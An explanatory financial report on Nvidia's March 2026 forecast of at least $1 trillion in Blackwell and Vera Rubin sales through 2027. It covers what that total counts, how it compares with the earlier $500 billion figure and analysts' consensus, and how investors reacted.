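# Nvidia's March 2026 forecast of $1 trillion in Blackwell and Vera Rubin sales through 2027

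## Nvidia's AI systems, its fiscal calendar and what "visibility" means

On 16 March 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, forecast at least $1 trillion in sales of the company's Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems over the calendar years 2025 to 2027. In October 2025 he had forecast $500 billion for 2025 and 2026.

Blackwell and Vera Rubin are successive generations of Nvidia's systems for running artificial intelligence in data centers. Blackwell made up most of Nvidia's data center sales in 2025 and 2026, and Vera Rubin began production shipments in the quarter ending October 2026. Nvidia built its early business on graphics chips for video games, but data centers brought in $194 billion of its $216 billion revenue, or about nine-tenths, in the year to January 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026).

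### What a customer buys

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that carries out thousands of simple calculations at once. Games need this because every pixel on the screen requires its own calculation. The central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in any computer, works through a few streams of instructions very quickly. The AI models behind chatbots are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a GPU can do them side by side. Programmers write code for Nvidia's GPUs using CUDA, the company's twenty-year-old software layer.

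A large model does not fit on one GPU, so it is split across several, which have to exchange data constantly. Slow links leave them idle. In the Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell, Nvidia linked GPUs in groups of eight. The main Blackwell and Vera Rubin products link 72 GPUs in one cabinet, or rack, so that software can treat the whole rack as one large processor. In the March keynote, NVIDIA (2026) gave the combined speed of these links as 130 terabytes a second for Blackwell and 260 for Vera Rubin.

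Each rack contains CPUs as well as GPUs. The CPUs prepare data and run ordinary programs. Grace CPUs are paired with Blackwell GPUs, and Vera CPUs with Rubin GPUs, hence the name Vera Rubin. Network adapters and switches connect the rack to its neighbors, since a big data center runs many racks on one job. The Vera Rubin rack is entirely liquid-cooled, and the water can be as warm as 45°C, so the data center needs much less energy for chilling. Huang said installation now takes two hours instead of two days. Some customers buy subsystems or single modules instead of full racks and finish the machine themselves.

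Data center builders measure size in electrical power more than in racks. On NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang estimated that a one-gigawatt data center contains roughly $30 billion of Nvidia products if it uses Blackwell, and more if it uses Rubin. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Customers use the machines for training and inference. In training, the computer processes many examples and gradually adjusts the model's numbers to improve its outputs. In inference, it runs the trained model to produce answers or actions. Inference continues after training ends, for as long as anyone uses the model, and every request takes computing time.

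The usual measure of inference is the token, a small unit of text or other data, often a word or part of one. Models read and produce tokens, and the companies that run them commonly charge per million tokens. In the keynote, Huang described price tiers ranging from free through $3, $6 and $45 to a possible future $150 per million tokens. A researcher who used 50 million tokens a day at the top price would spend $7,500 a day. Nvidia's executives often call data centers "AI factories", with tokens as the product.

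The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few biggest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. They use part of the equipment for their own services and rent out the rest. A neocloud is a newer company whose main business is renting out AI computing, such as CoreWeave, which Huang described as built solely to host GPUs. Since May 2026, NVIDIA (2026) has divided data center revenue into "Hyperscale", meaning the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise", which covers neoclouds and most other buyers.

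The company that pays Nvidia is often not the one that will use the machines. Nvidia's direct customers include server manufacturers and distributors, which sell on to cloud providers and AI developers. The user can also be a cloud provider's customer. In November 2025, for example, Nvidia was serving OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, through Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so OpenAI's demand for computing reached Nvidia as orders from other companies.

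### From a plan to revenue

A neocloud that wants to open a data center full of Vera Rubin racks in the autumn of 2027 starts by looking for a site, a power supply and a lender. It tells Nvidia how many racks it expects to need and may issue a press release. None of this has to be binding. In its filing for the quarter to 26 April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) cautioned that publicly announced intentions to buy its products are "often non-binding and may not result in committed volumes". For example, when Nvidia's executives spoke in November 2025 of helping OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts, the two companies were still working toward a definitive agreement.

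The plan becomes a purchase order when the neocloud, or the server maker that will build its racks, orders a stated quantity on stated terms. A purchase order is much firmer than a plan, but still not certain. NVIDIA lists cancelled and deferred orders among its risks and acknowledges that customers have changed orders in the past.

Nvidia then has to get the machines made, and it owns no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung make the chips; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory; and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron do assembly and testing. Some of these supplies have taken more than twelve months to arrive, so for racks due in autumn 2027, Nvidia may have to reserve capacity by autumn 2026, quite possibly before the neocloud has ordered anything. In practice, Nvidia often buys supplies before customers place orders, based on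 its own estimate of demand.

As of 26 April 2026, Nvidia had $119 billion in supply commitments, which are promises to buy components and manufacturing capacity. Of this, $95 billion was due before the end of January 2027. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements until it places firm orders, but doing so may cost it money.

The H20, a Hopper-generation chip that Nvidia designed for China, shows how expected sales can fall through. After the US government restricted its export, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to April 2025 for inventory and purchase obligations it no longer needed. Later that year, sales to China seemed possible again. But H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, and Colette Kress, then chief financial officer, told investors that sizable purchase orders "never materialized", citing geopolitics and Chinese competition.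 The sales fell through even though Nvidia had not misjudged the chip or the general demand for computing.

A single late component can delay shipment of a whole system, and a customer whose building has no power yet may prefer to wait. Nvidia records revenue when control of the product passes to its customer, and payment is normally due shortly after delivery. If that customer is a server maker, Nvidia can book the sale before the neocloud has switched anything on. Nvidia's revenue therefore measures deliveries, regardless of how much the machines are used afterwards.

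### Where visibility lies on this path

"Visibility" is Nvidia's word for future sales that it expects with high confidence, based on purchase orders and customers' stated plans. It includes orders that Nvidia has received but not yet shipped, and planned purchases that customers have not yet ordered. Nvidia decides how firm a plan must be to count. In the keynote, Huang described the earlier $500 billion as "very high confidence demand and purchase orders". Alongside the $1 trillion, the shareholder letter in the *Annual Review* cites both additional purchase orders and the plans that Amazon and Google have announced for expansion through 2027.

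The headline totals run from the start of 2025, so they combine sales already made with sales still expected. On the November 2025 call, Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, recalled that $150 billion of the $500 billion had already shipped when Huang announced it, and asked whether $350 billion remained. Kress broadly confirmed this and said the number would grow as more orders came in. Visibility is therefore a figure for a particular date, and it can fall with cancellations or rise with new customers.

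Guidance differs from visibility. On the same call, Kress reported visibility of $500 billion through the end of calendar 2026 and gave formal guidance of $65 billion in total revenue for the next quarter, plus or minus 2%. Guidance covers everything Nvidia sells, over about three months, within a stated margin. Because Nvidia's lead times are long, much of what it will ship in the coming quarter is already in production, and the forecast depends largely on the late stages of production and delivery. Revenue for that quarter was $68.1 billion, somewhat above the top of the range. A good record of forecasting one quarter ahead is only weak evidence about sales two years out, where much of the total depends on buildings, loans and power connections that do not yet exist.

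Nvidia's filings are little help in checking visibility against a contractual backlog, meaning the value of signed contracts that a company has still to fulfil. At 26 April 2026 Nvidia disclosed $2.6 billion of revenue still to come from contracts longer than a year, a tiny fraction of any figure Huang had mentioned. This does not refute the forecast. US accounting rules let companies leave out contracts of a year or less, and most of the $2.6 billion was deferred revenue, which comes largely from items such as support and cloud services. The disclosure need not include plans or hardware orders that Nvidia expects to fill within a year.

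But the filing does show that Nvidia held just $297 million of customers' advance payments on that date, against the $119 billion of its own commitments to suppliers. If large buyers cancelled, Nvidia would have few deposits to fall back on. It would have to rely on whatever protection the purchase orders contain, its freedom to adjust its own supply agreements, and the chance of selling the same racks to someone else. Resale is probably strong protection while GPUs are scarce, but it would be much weaker in a general downturn, when many customers would want to cancel at once.

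### The fiscal calendar

Huang's forecast uses calendar years, but Nvidia reports its results by fiscal year. Each fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered for the calendar year in which it ends, so the third quarter of fiscal 2026 ended in October 2025. Most fiscal years have 52 weeks, but fiscal 2027 has 53.

| Fiscal year | First day | Last day | Weeks | Closest calendar year |
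|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27 January 2025 | 25 January 2026 | 52 | 2025 |
| 2027 | 26 January 2026 | 31 January 2027 | 53 | 2026 |
| 2028 | 1 February 2027 | 30 January 2028 | 52 | 2027 |

The three fiscal years last 1,099 days in total, and the three calendar years of the forecast last 1,095. The two periods are almost the same length and are offset by only about four weeks, so it is reasonable to compare the sum of three years of annual results with the $1 trillion.

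The fiscal total differs slightly from the calendar total because it leaves out the first 26 days of January 2025 and includes 30 days of January 2028, which raises it for a growing company. NVIDIA (2026) reported that revenue in the quarter to 25 January 2026 was 73% higher than a year before, which puts the year-earlier quarter at about $39 billion and the missing days at about $11 billion. At the pace of the quarter to April 2026, when revenue was $81.6 billion, the 30 added days would bring in about $27 billion. The difference is roughly $16 billion, less than 2% of the forecast, though it will be larger if sales are running faster by January 2028.

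The extra week matters more for single quarters. The last quarter of fiscal 2027 has 14 weeks instead of 13, which would raise its revenue by nearly 8% at a constant weekly rate of sales. Growth figures based on that quarter need to be adjusted for the extra week.

The difference in products covered is a larger mismatch than the difference in dates. Total revenue includes gaming chips and other products outside the forecast, and even data center revenue, the closest figure that Nvidia regularly publishes, includes more than Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

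## What Huang forecast in March 2026, and what the figure counts

The $1 trillion was Nvidia's second multi-year sales total for Blackwell and Rubin. Huang announced the first, $500 billion, at Nvidia's GTC developer conference in Washington on 28 October 2025. According to the transcript *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), he claimed "visibility into half a trillion dollars" of cumulative Blackwell and early Rubin sales through 2026. He added, "This is how much business is on the books."

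He also gave the forecast in GPUs. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs over that generation's life, excluding China. It now expected a total of 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs, including 6 million Blackwells already shipped. A Hopper package contains one GPU chip and a Blackwell package contains two, and Huang seems to have counted chips. If so, the forecast is equivalent to 10 million packages, 2.5 times the Hopper total rather than five times.

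Huang then mistakenly placed the whole $500 billion in "the next five quarters". Nvidia's finance team corrected him, as Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA's CEO "Misspoke" About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin*. The total covered all shipments in 2025 and 2026, and about 30% of it had already shipped, which is consistent with 6 million GPUs out of 20 million. It also included networking products such as NVLink, which connects the GPUs inside a rack, and InfiniBand, which connects racks to one another. Zuhair put the remaining sales at $307 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the 30% figure, which would leave $350 billion, the remainder that Kress broadly accepted three weeks later.

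Kress stated the figure most precisely on NVIDIA's earnings call of 19 November 2025. She said the company had visibility to half a trillion dollars "in Blackwell and Rubin revenue" from the start of 2025 to the end of calendar 2026. She thus specified the start date and the accounting category, both of which Huang had left vague. She also gave two examples of business that might add to the total, an agreement with Saudi Arabia for 400,000 to 600,000 more GPUs over three years and a first deal with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

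On 2 December, at a UBS conference in Arizona, an interviewer asked Kress about the 10-gigawatt plan with OpenAI. She replied that the two companies still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). iTiger's *NVIDIA CFO Clarifies $500 Billion Chip Orders Exclude OpenAI Deal* quotes her as adding that the $500 billion "doesn't include any work we're doing for the next phase with OpenAI".

Over the next three months Nvidia indicated to investors that the figure was out of date but did not replace it. In January 2026 Huang told a CNBC reporter that he would not update it regularly, while Kress said it had "definitely gotten larger", according to Reportify's *Jensen Huang Won't Regularly Update Nvidia's $500B AI Visibility*. On NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), on 25 February, Kress expected revenue to rise in every quarter of calendar 2026 and to exceed what the $500 billion had included.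 She believed Nvidia had the inventory and supply commitments for shipments into 2027. Investors who heard the call should have expected a larger number soon, with GTC less than three weeks away.

### The keynote of 16 March

Huang gave the forecast about 52 minutes into his speech in San Jose. In NVIDIA's transcript, he begins with "Last year at this time" and recalls the earlier figure of $500 billion, which he describes as "very high confidence demand and purchase orders". He then gives the new figure: "I see through 2027. At least $1 trillion."

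Huang misdated the $500 billion figure. "Last year at this time" would be March 2025, but the figure dates from October 2025, 139 days before the keynote. He had probably confused two conferences, because in the same passage he places himself both "a few short months" after the Washington event and one year after the last San Jose one. NVIDIA (2026), in its published highlights of the conference, and Jon Peddie Research (2026) repeat the mistake, dating the figure to "one year ago". Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) has the right month. The wrong date makes it seem that Nvidia took a year to double its outlook, when it took less than five months, although the new figure also covers an extra year of sales.

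In the announcement itself, Huang gave no start date, named no products, and did not say whether the trillion dollars meant revenue, orders or something else. Listeners had to infer all of this from his preceding sentences. "Through 2027" could have meant the period from 2025, as with the old figure, or only the remaining 21 months, which would have been a far more aggressive forecast. NVIDIA (2026) specified the period in its live blog of the keynote, which referred to revenue "from 2025 through 2027".

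Right after giving the number, Huang said "we are going to be short" and that he was certain computing demand would be much higher. "Short" could mean that the estimate would prove too low or that Nvidia would not have enough systems to sell. If he meant the second, $1 trillion is closer to an estimate of what Nvidia can deliver than of what customers want.

Huang explained the forecast several times in the following days. On the morning of 17 March he told CNBC (2026) that Nvidia already had high-confidence visibility of more than $1 trillion, with 21 months of new orders still to come. He joked to analysts about the estimate's precision, saying "It is also not 94 digits of accuracy" (Constellation Research, *Nvidia GTC 2026*, 2026). At a press conference, also on 17 March, he said the total was "likely to be larger than $1 trillion" (Nellis and Cherney, *Nvidia sales opportunity for Blackwell,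 Rubin chips more than $1 trillion*, 2026). This was slightly bolder than the keynote's "at least" $1 trillion, because it meant that he expected to exceed that minimum.

Kress restated the forecast on 20 May, on NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). She expressed "full confidence in the $1 trillion in Blackwell and Rubin revenue" from 2025 through calendar 2027, and based that confidence on Nvidia's work with its suppliers. She left out "at least" and "likely to be larger", but Huang talked openly about sales above $1 trillion in the questions afterwards.

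### Revenue, orders or demand

News outlets and analysts described the two totals differently. Axios described the $1 trillion as revenue and the earlier $500 billion as orders. Reuters' *Nvidia bets on AI inference as chip revenue opportunity hits $1 trillion* (2026) used the term "revenue opportunity", while Constellation Research referred to orders and Jon Peddie Research to a "purchase order pipeline". The previous October, Otto (2025) had called the $500 billion "cumulative demand" in *Nvidia GTC in DC Blackwell expectations increase*.

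All of them had some basis in what Huang said. Within a few minutes during the keynote, he called the $500 billion "demand and purchase orders" and "an enormous amount of revenue", and the $1 trillion "an enormous amount of infrastructure". With the analysts, he combined several terms: "high confidence, strong visibility, demand forecast, purchase orders of $1 trillion plus".

Orders, revenue and demand are different quantities. If a cloud company orders $10 billion of racks in November 2027 for delivery the following spring, that adds $10 billion to Nvidia's 2027 orders but nothing to its revenue before 2028. If another company has ordered nothing by March 2026, but Nvidia expects it to order in early 2027 and take delivery by that December, its purchases belong in a March 2026 revenue forecast but are not yet in Nvidia's order book. If a third company wants twice as many racks as Nvidia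 can build, the half it never receives counts only as demand.

Nvidia has confirmed that the figure counts revenue. Kress used the word "revenue" for the old figure in November 2025 and for the new one in May 2026, and as chief financial officer she was the person most likely to choose it carefully. Longport likewise reported from Huang's remarks of 17 March that Nvidia expected to book and deliver more than $1 trillion of business.

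The phrase "purchase order pipeline" overstates how firm the total was, because the $1 trillion also included sales that customers had not yet ordered. Neither Huang nor Kress said in these statements how much of it was already revenue, how much was on order and how much was only expected.

### Which products the total includes

Huang said on CNBC that the figure covered "not anything else, just Blackwell and Rubin". He told the analysts that he had included only the products in the previous year's figure so that the two could be compared, and that Nvidia had not then been selling stand-alone processors or anything based on technology from Groq, a chip startup.

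| Item | In the $1 trillion? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, including Blackwell Ultra | Yes | Huang and Kress, throughout |
| Rubin, with the Vera processors in its racks | Yes | Huang and Kress, throughout |
| Rubin Ultra | No | Huang to analysts, March 2026 |
| Feynman, the generation after Rubin | No | Huang to analysts, March 2026 |
| Networking | Sources conflict; probably yes when sold with the systems | See below |
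| Stand-alone Vera processors | No | Huang, March and May 2026 |
| Storage processors | No | Huang on CNBC, March 2026 |
| Groq-based processors | No | Huang, March and May 2026 |
| Rubin CPX | Unclear | An analyst assumed not; Huang did not address it |
| Hopper | No | Not among the named products |
| Data center sales to China | Almost certainly not | Huang, October 2025; Nvidia's quarterly guidance |

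Nvidia counts Blackwell Ultra, the improved version of Blackwell, as Blackwell. The GB300, the system in which it sells Blackwell Ultra, brought in about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to October 2025. But Huang left Rubin Ultra out of his forecast. If Nvidia ships Rubin Ultra before the end of 2027 and reports it simply as Rubin, the forecast will look more successful than it was, because the total will include sales he had excluded. Kress did not repeat this exclusion in May.

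The $1 trillion forecast counts a Vera processor only if Nvidia sells it with Rubin GPUs. Every two Rubin GPUs come with one Vera, and Huang said in May that Nvidia charges for those processors too, so their price is part of a Vera Rubin sale. Selling Vera without GPUs was a new business. Kress reported visibility to nearly $20 billion of "total CPU revenue" for the year, and when Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked what this covered, Huang replied that it was for stand-alone processors only.

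Marketing adds to the confusion because Nvidia's "Vera Rubin platform" covers more than the "Rubin" in the forecast. When NVIDIA (2026) announced the platform on the day of the keynote, it included racks of Groq-based processors, called LPX, along with storage and Ethernet racks. Huang agreed when CNBC's Jim Cramer suggested that Groq was not part of the $1 trillion.

On the May call, James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked what might take Nvidia above $1 trillion. He believed that the total excluded racks of Vera processors, LPX and Rubin CPX, a chip for handling long inputs to AI models. Huang named three sources of growth, putting a growing share of the leading AI developers' business first, stand-alone Vera processors second and LPX third. He did not mention CPX. More business from AI developers would raise the forecast total, because it would largely mean more sales of Blackwell and Rubin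 systems. Stand-alone Vera processors and LPX would add to Nvidia's revenue but not to that total.

### The conflict over networking

The sources disagree on only one large item, networking. After the 17 March press conference, Nellis and Cherney reported that the estimate left out Nvidia's "range of networking chips", its CPUs, the Groq-based chips and Rubin Ultra. A shorter version of their report lists only networking and the Groq-based processors as exclusions. Huang's interview with CNBC supports them on networking. He said that Nvidia sells networking, CPUs and storage processors, among other things, "in addition to" the $500 billion.

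But this contradicts Nvidia's correction of October 2025, which included InfiniBand and NVLink in the $500 billion. Not everyone had accepted the wider scope. Dolphin Research, for example, treated the remaining $350 billion as revenue from GPUs alone, added networking, and estimated more than $420 billion of data center revenue over five quarters.

Nvidia's results show that the correction was right about the old figure. In November 2025, Kress said that Nvidia had shipped $50 billion toward the $500 billion in the latest quarter. Data center revenue that quarter was $51 billion, including about $2 billion from Hopper and $8.2 billion from networking. Excluding Hopper leaves about $49 billion, close to her number. Excluding networking as well leaves about $41 billion, which is too low to round to $50 billion.

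The $150 billion that Nvidia said it had shipped by late October 2025 also suggests that networking is included. Nvidia's total data center revenue from late January to October was about $132 billion, including roughly $20 billion from networking. The missing weeks of January would add at most $11 billion. That total is still slightly below $150 billion, so the estimate must have been generous or have included some Blackwell sales from late 2024. If the estimate had excluded networking, it would have been far too high.

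That leaves two ways to read the $1 trillion. The first takes Huang's CNBC remark and the Reuters report literally, so the total excludes networking. The two forecasts would then cover different products, and the outlook would have more than doubled on a like-for-like basis. Networking made up about 16% of data center revenue in the year to January 2026 and 20% in the quarter to April. At those shares, $1 trillion of computing products would come with another $190 billion to $250 billion of networking.

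The other reading is that the total includes the networking Nvidia sells as part of Blackwell and Rubin systems, and that Huang meant equipment sold separately. Nvidia does make such sales. It lets customers combine its networking with other companies' hardware, and it has agreed to let Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use NVLink with Amazon's own chips. But it is hard to see how the price of Nvidia's own racks could leave out networking. Huang said in February that every rack comes with nine switch units of two chips each, and he called networking "one big part of our platform".

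The second reading is more likely to be correct. It fits Huang's explanation that he had kept the previous year's basis, and networking is not among the exclusions that Constellation Research quotes from his meeting with analysts. His answer to Schneider in May is stronger evidence. If the forecast left out some $200 billion of networking, Huang would have had an obvious reason to mention it when Schneider asked about revenue above $1 trillion. Instead, he put stand-alone processors second, a business worth about $20 billion a year, and did not mention networking.

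Customers can buy from Nvidia the InfiniBand or Ethernet switches that connect racks to one another, either in the same order as the racks or separately. Neither Huang nor Kress has explained how the forecast treats each case.

### China and OpenAI

No one at Nvidia seems to have said outright that the $1 trillion excludes China, although according to Longport's account of the 17 March remarks, Huang left out new regions and markets. When Huang compared Blackwell with Hopper in Washington, he said "we're excluding China". He was pointing at a chart of both generations and may have meant only the Hopper count, which sales to China would have raised. Nvidia's guidance in November, February and May assumed no data center computing revenue from China, but guidance covers a single quarter.

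The forecast counts only Blackwell and Vera Rubin products, so it excludes the Hopper chips that Nvidia had been trying to sell in China. These were the H20 and later the H200, for which the US government had approved some licenses by early 2026. Even if Chinese customers began buying H200s in quantity, the sales would raise Nvidia's data center revenue but not count toward the forecast.

The status of OpenAI's 10-gigawatt plan is less clear. In December, Kress left it out of the $500 billion because the companies had not signed an agreement. In February, Huang believed they were close to one, but neither he nor Kress said in March or May whether the new total included any of the plan. At Huang's estimate of about $30 billion of Nvidia products per gigawatt, the whole plan would mean about $300 billion in sales, though much of that could come after 2027.

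## How much of the trillion was new

Huang's total doubled in less than five months, although demand for Nvidia's systems had not. Both totals start at the beginning of 2025, so they count the same early sales, and the second covers an extra year. Oreskovic (2026) explained this in *The day tech stood still to watch the Jensen Huang show*, published in Fortune on 17 March. From the chart Huang had shown on stage, he concluded that only $500 billion of the $1 trillion was new demand.

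Even $500 billion is too much if "new" means demand that had appeared since October. The October total covered sales only through 2026, so it excluded any 2027 sales Nvidia already expected, such as GPUs due that year under the three-year Saudi agreement. If Nvidia had expected 2027 sales to match those of 2026, extending the forecast through 2027 would have added about $300 billion with no change in the outlook.

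Sales per year are a fairer comparison. The October total averaged $250 billion a year and the March total $333 billion, a rise of one-third. Part of that rise comes from including a later year in the average, since a growing company sells more each year.

### What 2025 had already contributed

By the time of the keynote, Nvidia had reported its results up to 25 January 2026, the end of its fiscal 2026. Data center revenue for that fiscal year was $193.7 billion, of which $162.4 billion came from computing and $31.4 billion from networking. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports $62.3 billion for the last quarter and $51.2 billion for the quarter before. Fortune (2025) reported roughly $41 billion for the quarter to July 2025, which leaves about $39 billion for the quarter to April.

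Sales in calendar 2025 contributed at most about $187 billion to the forecast. That estimate spreads each quarter's revenue evenly over its days and still includes Hopper sales, which the forecast excludes.

Nvidia reported $2 billion of Hopper sales for the quarter to October, only 4% of data center revenue. The share must have been much higher earlier in the year, when Nvidia was still increasing Blackwell production. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley estimated about $25 billion of Hopper computing sales for the whole of 2025, according to the Miami Herald's *Morgan Stanley raises Nvidia stock price target ahead of earnings*. His estimate dates from May 2026 but covers sales that were complete by March. If Nvidia sold another $2 billion of Hopper in the last quarter, it sold about $21 billion in the first half of the fiscal year, nearly a third of computing revenue in that period. That is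 plausible, since Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China for part of that time.

The rest of Moore's breakdown is harder to accept. He added roughly $30 billion of networking and $155 billion of Blackwell and Rubin, which brings his 2025 total to $210 billion, well above what Nvidia reported. His own multi-year totals imply only about $186 billion for that year. Subtracting only networking from $186 billion leaves $156 billion, close to his Blackwell and Rubin figure, so that figure probably still includes the Hopper sales.

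Other analysts' estimates were no better. *Nvidia earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) gave a consensus of $93.7 billion for Blackwell revenue in fiscal 2026. Computing revenue other than Hopper was probably about $90 billion in the second half alone, so the consensus would leave almost nothing for the first half. Otto noted that only 13 sources estimated Blackwell revenue separately, compared with 31 for data center revenue, and suspected that some analysts were not separating Blackwell from other revenue.

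Subtracting Moore's $25 billion from $194 billion leaves $169 billion, including some networking that Nvidia sold with Hopper systems. Nvidia's own running count gives a higher figure: adding two months at the next quarter's pace to the $150 billion it had shipped by late October yields about $195 billion for the year. Because the evidence is inconsistent, the full $194 billion is a reasonable working figure if treated as a maximum.

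### Dividing the rest between 2026 and 2027

The sales needed in 2027 follow by subtraction:

2027 sales = $1,000 billion − 2025 sales − 2026 sales

Counting $194 billion for 2025, sales in 2026 and 2027 must total $806 billion to reach $1 trillion. The forecast did not include separate figures for those two years. The growth it implies for 2027 depends heavily on the split, because each extra billion in 2026 both raises the base for measuring that growth and reduces the sales needed in 2027.

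If 2026 sales are only the $306 billion implied by the October total ($500 billion minus $194 billion), 2027 sales must rise 63% to $500 billion for Nvidia to reach $1 trillion. If 2026 sales are $350 billion, 2027 sales must rise 30% to $456 billion. If 2026 sales are $403 billion, Nvidia could reach $1 trillion with no growth in 2027, but 2026 sales would have to be more than double those of 2025.

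Quarterly growth rates help show which of these paths was realistic. On 12 March, analysts on average expected data center revenue of $72.6 billion for the quarter to April and $336.7 billion for fiscal 2027, according to Visible Alpha's *Nvidia post earnings review* (2026). The table shows the constant quarterly growth rate, from that April quarter onward, needed to reach each year's total. The calculation counts all data center revenue as Blackwell and Rubin sales and ignores the extra week in fiscal 2027.

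| 2026 sales | 2027 sales needed | Rise from 2026 to 2027 | Growth per quarter in 2026 | Growth per quarter in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $306 billion (October total) | $500 billion | 63% | 3.5% | 18% |
| $337 billion (analysts' consensus) | $469 billion | 39% | 10% | 8% |
| $350 billion | $456 billion | 30% | 12.5% | 4% |

The $306 billion path is implausible. Data center revenue had grown by 25% and 22% in the two latest quarters, but on this path growth would have had to fall almost to zero for the rest of 2026 and then jump to 18% a quarter. The growth Kress forecast on Nvidia's February call had in effect ruled this out. The 63% rise is therefore a poor guide to what Nvidia expected, because it combines a new total with an old estimate for 2026.

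The $350 billion path is easier to believe, and it makes the forecast look much less aggressive. On that path, sales over 2025 and 2026, the period both totals cover, would total $544 billion, only 9% more than the October total. Nvidia would then reach $1 trillion even if growth slowed to 4% a quarter in 2027.

Removing Hopper lowers the implied sales growth for 2027 in one case and raises it in the other. With $169 billion for 2025, the October total implies $331 billion for 2026, so the implied growth to $500 billion in 2027 falls from 63% to 51%. But if 2026 sales stay at $350 billion, 2027 sales must be $25 billion higher to reach the same total, and the implied growth rises from 30% to 37%.

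All these figures are minimums, because Huang forecast "at least" $1 trillion. Nvidia's management expected more orders for 2027 over the next six to nine months, according to Longport's *Wall Street Commentary GTC*. Wolfe Research, cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Wolfe Research* (2026), also treated the $1 trillion as a minimum because customers were still signing deals for 2027. If the total came to $1.1 trillion instead of $1 trillion, and 2026 sales were $350 billion, 2027 sales would be $556 billion, a rise of 59% instead of 30%.

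### How far it exceeded analysts' expectations

Analysts' forecasts had already passed the October total before Huang replaced it. The consensus, which is the average of forecasts published by analysts at banks and research firms, had been rising since the autumn. After the October announcement, Morningstar's *Nvidia* derived about $300 billion of data center revenue for 2026 from the old total, and that figure was above the FactSet consensus at the time. The Visible Alpha consensus for fiscal 2027 was $311 billion by 23 February 2026, as Otto reported, and $337 billion by 12 March.

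The estimates for 2027 are less exact. *Nvidia stock rating reiterated at Buy by BofA ahead of GTC event* reported shortly before the conference that analysts expected about $750 billion of data center revenue for 2026 and 2027 combined. After the keynote, Longport quoted a Bank of America estimate that Wall Street had previously expected about $970 billion for 2025 through 2027. Subtracting 2025 leaves $776 billion, somewhat more than the earlier figure.

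| Data center revenue, $ billion | 2026 | 2027 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, from the $750 billion estimate | 337 | 413 | 750 |
| Consensus, from the $970 billion estimate | 337 | 439 | 776 |
| Huang's minimum, with 2026 at consensus | 337 | 469 | 806 |
| Huang's minimum, with $350 billion in 2026 | 350 | 456 | 806 |

Forecasts of Nvidia's total revenue support the higher estimate. *Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin Chips Will Have $1 Trillion in Lifetime Sales* puts the consensus at $369 billion for fiscal 2027 and $480 billion for fiscal 2028. If data centers keep the 91.5% share of revenue they had in the latest quarter, they would bring in $338 billion and $439 billion in those years. The article appeared after the keynote, so some analysts may have already raised their 2028 forecasts. But its 2027 figure almost exactly matches the consensus of 12 March, which suggests that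 most had not.

On these numbers, Huang's minimum was $30 billion to $56 billion, or 4% to 7%, above consensus for the two years. If 2026 matched consensus, the whole difference would fall in 2027, where it amounts to 7% to 14%. JPMorgan's analysts similarly estimated $50 billion to $70 billion of upside for the two years.

The real gap was probably a little larger, because the consensus covers all data center revenue and Huang's total covers only Blackwell and Rubin. Excluding the $25 billion of Hopper sales in 2025, Nvidia would need $831 billion over the next two years to reach his total, $55 billion to $81 billion above consensus. Groq-based systems, stand-alone processors and Rubin Ultra would add to that, though in March 2026 nobody outside Nvidia had a good basis for estimating their sales.

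Banks described the same gap in very different terms. Bank of America considered the forecast basically in line with expectations. According to Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs Quick Commentary on Jensen Huang's GTC Speech* (2026), Goldman Sachs thought the forecast matched its own estimates but far exceeded the market's. Goldman took the total to include networking as well as computing, so a narrower reading of the forecast does not explain its stronger wording. Bank of America's description fits the three-year figures better. Wolfe's description of 2027 alone as "pretty healthy upside" is also fair, since a difference of 7% to 14% in one year's sales is substantial for a company of Nvidia's size.

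Morningstar's second note on Nvidia, published after the keynote, went further and inferred "much more than" $500 billion of data center revenue for fiscal 2028. The $1 trillion forecast alone does not support that figure. It leaves $500 billion for that year only if 2026 is as weak as the October total implied, and Morningstar expected a "stellar" 2026. Revenue well above $500 billion would require either a final total above Huang's minimum or large sales of the products he had left out. Morningstar thought large sales of those products were possible, citing Nvidia's estimate that Groq-based systems might eventually handle a quarter of inference work.

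Analysts were also raising their forecasts quickly. Between 23 February and 12 March, after a single set of quarterly results, they added $26 billion for fiscal 2027 alone. The $1 trillion exceeded what they already expected by perhaps two or three times that amount.

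## How investors and analysts responded in March 2026

On the day of the keynote, Nvidia's shares closed below their price when Huang began speaking. They jumped when he announced the $1 trillion forecast but lost the whole gain before the close, according to Sherwood News' *Nvidia keeps giving Wall Street everything it wants* (2026). Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that the shares peaked at 4.8% above the previous close and ended the day at $183.22, up 1.7%. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose 1%. Nvidia's market value, which Oreskovic put at $4.45 trillion, fell by about $135 billion between the peak and the close.

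The shares fell another 0.7% on 17 March. They had traded between roughly $180 and $190 for months, and they stayed in that range after the largest sales forecast in the company's history.

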